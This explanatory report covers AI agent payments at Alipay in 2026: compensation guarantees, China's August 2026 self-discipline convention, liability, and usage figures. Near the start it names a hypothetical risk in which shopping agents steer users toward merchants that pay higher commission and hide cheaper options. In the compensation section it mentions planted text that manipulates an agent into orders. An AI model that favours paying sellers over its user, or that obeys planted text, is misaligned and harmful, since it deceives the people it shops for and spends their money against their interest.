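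Lu also wanted compatible standards. Companies and card networks had issued more than ten agent-payment protocols in the previous year. According to 财新网, he sees some incompatibility as normal early on but thinks it could become a new barrier. Caixin's *AI Agent Payment Risks Catch PBOC’s Eye* (2026) describes the central bank's aims as reducing risk, preventing a fragmented market and securing Chinese influence over the technology.

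Confirmation and limits do little to stop an agent from favouring sellers who pay higher commission. 李 imagines two products that both meet the user's needs, one cheaper and the other from a merchant who pays the platform more. If the agent recommends the second, the user sees an acceptable product at an acceptable price and approves it, possibly without ever seeing the cheaper one. 李 also worries that platforms would gain power over merchants, who could no longer win a buyer's attention directly.

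李 thinks Ant wants to earn money from moving payments and supporting agents, rather than from influencing what people buy. That would reduce the conflict of interest at the payment stage, but the shopping agents that use Alipay would still have one. Alipay's own assistant, Abao, also makes choices for its users. For example, it picked the McDonald's branch for a reporter.

### Compensation

Alipay has extended an older promise, "you dare to pay, we dare to compensate" (你敢付，我敢赔), to AI payments. 唐辰 presents it as protection for users when something goes wrong. Ant International announced a similar guarantee against financial loss, AgentSafePay, around the time of its September agreement with Visa and Mastercard. 李 reports the launch but does not give the guarantee's terms.

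The terms matter because the four failures would lead to different claims. A user whose keys were stolen can say they never authorised the payment. A duplicate charge should be visible in the transaction record. A claim over planted text is harder to prove, because the user's own agent placed the order and someone has to find the text and show that it changed the outcome. The weakest claim is probably for a misread request, where a trusted agent bought the wrong item within the agreed price. A guarantee that covered only unauthorised payments would exclude misread requests, which are the most ordinary kind of mistake.

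The Alipay usage figures that Xinhua and 李 report don't separate out mistaken, disputed or compensated payments, so readers can't tell from them how often users need the promised compensation or how often Alipay pays it.

Good records would help with all four claims. In *Agent支付时代加速到来！WAIC现场直击* (涂, 2026), Li Yilong, a technology executive at the payments company Sunrate, says investigators should be able to replay a transaction like a video, from the instruction and its limits to the agent's reasoning and the risk checks. A replay would help show who made a mistake, but it wouldn't determine who pays if the instruction was ambiguous and everybody followed the rules.

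### The August 2026 convention

On 24 August 2026 the Payment and Clearing Association of China issued a self-discipline convention for agent payments that addresses these questions, under the guidance of the central bank. Caixin's *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments* (2026) calls it the country's first industry guidelines on the subject. The convention took effect the same day, according to People's Daily's *智能体支付应用迎来行业自律公约* (2026).

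The convention covers association members that use AI, with a user's authorisation and according to the user's real intention, to deal with online services and to start and carry out payments. The words "real intention" matter because an agent influenced by planted text can be authorised and still not do what the user intended.

*严防越权支付行为，探索建立KYA机制！智能体支付应用自律公约正式出台* (张, 2026) gives the fullest account of members' duties. Only licensed institutions may handle the core work of managing accounts, processing transactions and settling funds. Members must verify the user's identity and willingness to pay, sign a clear authorisation agreement, and use measures such as transaction limits to stop an agent from overspending. They should also explore classifying agents by high, medium or low risk, and keeping tamper-proof evidence of the user's authorisation, the model's decisions, the payment instruction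 and the risk checks.

The liability principle is that whoever provides the payment service is responsible for it. Members bear the main responsibility for the security of users' accounts, transactions, money and information. This suggests that the payment company is responsible if a key is stolen or a payment exceeds the user's limits. It's less clear whether the principle covers a secure, properly authorised payment for the wrong shoes.

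The convention also requires members to guard against algorithmic discrimination and excessive encouragement to spend, and bars them from using exclusive deals, forced bundling or low-price subsidies to restrict users' choices. These rules are related to the commission problem, but 张 mentions no duty to tell users when a seller has paid for a recommendation. Xinhua's *中国支付清算协会发布《智能体支付应用自律公约》* (2026) adds that members must handle complaints and give users an easy way to switch agent payments off.

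Requirements become stricter as agents gain independence. *防范AI支付风险，智能体支付应用自律公约落地* (杜川, 2026) describes three stages: the agent assists with a payment, pays by itself under preset conditions, or does so under broad conditions. Before offering either kind of independent payment to the public, a member must file with the association, test the service's security, and prepare human support and a way to roll the service back. Alipay's target-price and restock purchases, announced less than three weeks later, seem to belong to the middle stage.

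The convention is soft regulation. The association calls it flexible self-discipline and asks members only to "explore" several of the measures, and neither 张 nor 杜川 reports a penalty for breaking it. Neither gives a figure for the spending limits, so Alipay may have considerable freedom in setting them.

The State Council's *非银行支付机构监督管理条例* (2023), binding law since 1 May 2024, puts non-bank payment companies under the central bank's supervision, requires them to take measures against fraud and money laundering, and forbids them to harm other people's lawful interests. It defines their business as moving money on electronic instructions submitted by the payer or the payee. When an agent decides by itself that the conditions for a purchase are met, it is debatable whether the payer submitted the payment instruction or only gave the agent permission to buy.

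## How much developers, merchants and consumers use it

The more people let agents handle money, the more often someone has to settle who pays for an agent's mistake. Alipay's best-known usage figures count purchases through AI Pay, so they don't show how many sellers use the Payment MCP Server. Developers, merchants and consumers need separate counts, because a giveaway of free drinks could bring in a hundred million shoppers without adding any developers.

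### Developers

Alipay's plugin on Dify had 3,509 installs in May 2026. The plugin offers the same payment and refund functions as the MCP server, so its install count is the best public sign of how many developers have at least considered letting an agent collect money.

Alipay's Skills had far fewer installs in one directory, skills.sh. Its *alipay/ai* listing of seven Skills showed 60 installs in June 2026, 39 of them for two merchant Skills. The Skills for linking a wallet, paying a checkout link and paying a 402 bill had four installs each, quite possibly from the same four people.

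In May 2026, Pkg Stats showed 106 downloads for the package that relays calls to Alipay's remote MCP service, but not the period they covered.

Each of these counts covers one way of getting the software. ModelScope, ClawHub and the other sites that offer Alipay's tools would have their own counts. Installs are also a poor guide to payments, because a retailer might send a million bills from one install, while a student might only try the plugin in the sandbox.

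Tbox has larger numbers, but they cover use of its agents rather than payments. In July 2025, Ant launched a business edition of Tbox that included the payment MCP service. Huanqiu reported at the time that agents built on the platform, such as a guide to the Huangshan mountains, had served more than 100 tourism companies and 600,000 visitors. There is no figure for how many of those visitors paid for anything through an agent. Ant hoped to sign up at least 1,000 business customers by the end of 2025.

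Alipay doesn't appear to have published a count of developers who use the Payment MCP Server. In May 2026, it claimed to support 95% of OpenClaw-type agents, but that figure measures compatibility rather than use. Thousands of developers have probably tried Alipay's tools, but outsiders can't tell how many earn money with them.

### Merchants and services

Alipay mostly names the merchants that use its AI payment services without giving figures. Luckin Coffee has an AI agent in its app and mini-program that accepts AI Pay. The smart-glasses maker Rokid has a platform, Lingzhu, where developers build agents for its devices, and since December 2025 they have been able to add Alipay's AI payment. Alipay describes that connection as based on MCP, but it is unclear whether it uses the server from April 2025. Luckin's and Rokid's sales through agents are not public. In May 2026, the AI model companies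 MiniMax and Stepfun agreed to use Alipay's AI payment services for subscriptions and for topping up tokens, the units in which they charge for their models.

Bocha, a company that supplies web search to AI applications including DeepSeek, adopted Alipay's AI payment processing when the product launched in April. Financial IT's *Alipay Launches AI Payment Processing Product* (2026) reports that Bocha receives more than 30 million calls a day. This figure is Bocha's total traffic, of which Alipay bills only the calls made through a separate paid Skill.

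These calls cannot all be Alipay payments. At 30 million a day, Bocha would have handled about 780 million calls between the announcement on 30 April and 26 May, but AI Pay's total since its launch in 2025 was 300 million purchases as of 26 May.

The widest count of agents comes from APASS, Ant's system for checking them. By 11 September 2026, more than 1 million agents had connected to it and 110,000 of those were activated, according to 李, writing for DoNews. The connected agents came from 442 suppliers, an average of more than 2,000 each, so many are probably copies of the same product set up for different users or shops. It is unclear what an agent has to do to count as activated, and it may not have to make a payment.

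Merchants have been slow to build agents. At the Shanghai conference in September, Han Xinyi, Ant's chief executive and Alipay's chairman, called this a chicken-and-egg problem because users find few good merchant agents, and merchants who see few users don't want to pay to build one. Guo Tao, an investor quoted in Yicai's *Ant CEO Predicts 'Explosive Growth' in Agentic Commerce* (2026), warned that merchants would quickly lose interest if they saw no tangible benefit. The problem also exists outside China. 李 cites a June report by the payments company Checkout.com, in which 89% of British and American merchants were preparing for purchases by agents, but agents were involved in only 3% of transactions.

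### The February peak

Consumer use is much better documented. Ant Group (2026) announced that AI Pay processed over 120 million transactions in the week of 5–11 February and passed 100 million users by 23 February. Alipay has over a billion users, so about one in ten had used it.

Also that week, on 6 February, Alibaba began giving away 3 billion yuan through its Qwen app in a Lunar New Year promotion. According to Yicai's *Alibaba Rushes to Bolster AI App After Outages*, anyone who downloaded Qwen received a 25-yuan coupon for milk tea or holiday goods on Taobao's instant delivery service, and the first wave ran until 12 February. So many people joined on the first day that some couldn't open the page.

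Alibaba Cloud reported over 120 million orders through Qwen on 6–11 February, and Alipay reported over 120 million AI Pay transactions on 5–11 February. Neither figure shows how many Qwen orders went through AI Pay, but the overlap must be large. Forrester, a research firm, concluded that AI Pay's transactions came primarily from Qwen and were mainly for food and drink. The budget is also consistent with these figures, since 3 billion yuan is enough for exactly 120 million coupons of 25 yuan, although Alibaba kept some of the money for later waves.

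The items people bought also suggest that coupons drove the orders. EHangzhou's *Qwen manages nearly 200 million AI orders during Spring Festival* (2026) reported 55 million cups of milk tea, 35 million of fruit tea and 11 million of coffee. Caixin Global (2026) reported that over 130 million people used Qwen's shopping features between 6 and 17 February. If the nearly 200 million orders cover roughly the same period, the average shopper placed about one and a half orders, as one would expect from people collecting a free drink.

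The promotion probably explains nearly all of the peak, but the payments still show that Alipay's system can handle about 17 million agent purchases a day. They also show that a very large number of people will let an agent order something as inexpensive as a cup of tea for them. These buyers included 1.56 million people aged 60 or over who made their first online purchase through Qwen, according to Alibaba Cloud.

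### The pace after February

On 26 May, Alipay announced that AI Pay had processed 300 million transactions to date. Subtracting the record week leaves at most about 180 million for the following three and a half months, and fewer if AI Pay processed any transactions before 5 February.

| Period in 2026 | Days | AI Pay transactions | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–11 February | 7 | over 120 million | about 17 million |
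| 12 February–26 May | 104 | at most about 180 million | at most about 1.7 million |

The average therefore fell by about 90%. The ordinary level in spring was probably even lower, because the giveaway continued after 11 February. If the nearly 200 million Qwen orders in EHangzhou's report were placed between the start of the campaign and 23 February, and AI Pay handled most of them, about 100 million transactions remain for the next 92 days, or about 1.1 million a day.

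Other evidence supports a sharp drop. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Qwen had 73.5 million daily users on 7 February, according to the research firm QuestMobile, and that daily use of the AI apps fell after the holiday.

A million purchases a day is a lot for a new way of paying. Visa's pilots had completed "hundreds" of agent transactions by December 2025, according to Forrester. But it is a small number for Alipay, whose Alipay Tap! service passed 100 million transactions a day in January 2026. Alipay Tap! lets people pay by touching a phone to a shop's terminal.

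Use of AI Pay over the summer is harder to estimate. In mid-September, 李 gave the latest total as "over 300 million", the same figure as in May. Even at 1.1 million a day, the total should have passed 400 million by then. Use may have fallen further, but it seems more likely that Alipay hadn't updated the number, because its other September figures all showed growth.

### Whether agent payments are taking off

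The other figures were growth rates, and Alipay gave no starting numbers for them. It said that in the previous five months, the number of purchase tasks that users gave to agents had grown by 7 times and the average user's monthly payments by 3 times. It is unclear whether the task count includes every AI Pay purchase or only those that an agent makes on delegated authority.

Average use per person can also rise while total use falls. Suppose nine people make one payment a month each and another person makes six, for an average of 1.5. If the nine stop, the average rises to 6 while the total falls from 15 payments to 6. Something like this may have happened as people who came for free tea stopped using the service, though most of them had probably left before the five months began.

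李 accepts Alipay's totals but argues that they don't show agent payments taking off generally, because the great majority of the purchases are orders placed inside one super-app. The objection is fair. When someone orders milk tea in Qwen, Alibaba owns both the agent and the delivery service, and its affiliate Ant handles the payment, so the companies can agree on how to identify the agent and what it may buy. An agent that shops with unrelated merchants can't rely on such an agreement, and Alipay designed ACT and APASS for that case. 李's test is whether merchants start building agents because they earn money from them. Until then, he expects growth to depend on platforms pushing it.

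In August Han predicted "explosive growth" in commerce through agents within six to twelve months, and in the title of his September speech he declared that its "ChatGPT moment" had arrived. But at the same conference he admitted that everyone had been very optimistic since late 2025, and that adoption in 2026 had been much slower than people expected. He thought users needed time to feel safe, and noted that online payment took 10 to 15 years to become generally accepted. His admission deserves more weight than his forecast, because it describes what had already happened and Ant had no commercial reason to make it.

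His caution also fits what happened abroad. In March 2026, OpenAI closed Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside ChatGPT, after about five months. According to Forrester, Walmart had found that products sold directly in the chat converted at a third of the rate of products that sent shoppers to its own site.

Two surveys by Shanghai's consumer council suggest that doubts about AI's accuracy are a bigger obstacle than unwillingness to use agents. In results published in April, 91% of 3,200 people who followed the council's social media account were open to using agents, though these followers may not be typical consumers. In June, according to *AI带得动这届双十一吗？* (铁骥ViewPoint, 2026), 84.56% of 4,308 respondents had tried choosing products with AI, but only 16.06% thought it matched their needs accurately. Better payment technology won't persuade people to let an agent buy unsupervised if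 they doubt it will pick the right product.

### The November shopping season

李 hoped that Double 11, China's biggest online sale, would make the trend clearer. The sale runs from October to around 11 November and tests agents on a wider range of goods than milk tea. To prepare for it, Alibaba built Qwen into Taobao, JD.com promoted its own shopping assistant, and Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, connected its shop to the Doubao chatbot.

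The results published so far are inconclusive. 铁骥ViewPoint cites figures from the data firm Syntun showing that online retailers sold goods worth 1.03 trillion yuan by 31 October, but this total doesn't separate purchases by agents from the rest. *AI深度赋能2026年“双十一”* (张 and 阳, 2026), a Xinhua report of 11 November, describes merchants using AI for product design, customer service and marketing. People in the industry told Xinhua it would take longer to see whether the resulting orders justified the cost of running the models.

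Alibaba's results of 19 November cover July to September, which is too early to help. 杨 (2026), in *阿里2027财年第二季度财报*, reports that Qwen now handles tasks in more than 20 service areas but gives no number of orders. The division that includes the Qwen app lost 10.5 billion yuan in the quarter on revenue of 4.4 billion, partly because of the cost of running the app's models. 王汉星 (2026), in *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI*, writes that Alibaba had moved on from its lavish spending on Qwen at the start of the year to a few higher-value uses, such as office work. Another giveaway on February's scale therefore looks less likely, and future figures would be easier to interpret without one.

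Alipay announced AI Pay's record week in February one day after it ended, according to Deep News' *Alipay's AI Payment Service Processes Over 120 Million Transactions*. By early December, the company didn't appear to have published an AI Pay total for Double 11. It would probably have announced a new record, so AI Pay most likely didn't beat its February peak. But usage could have been well below that peak and still several times higher than in the spring.
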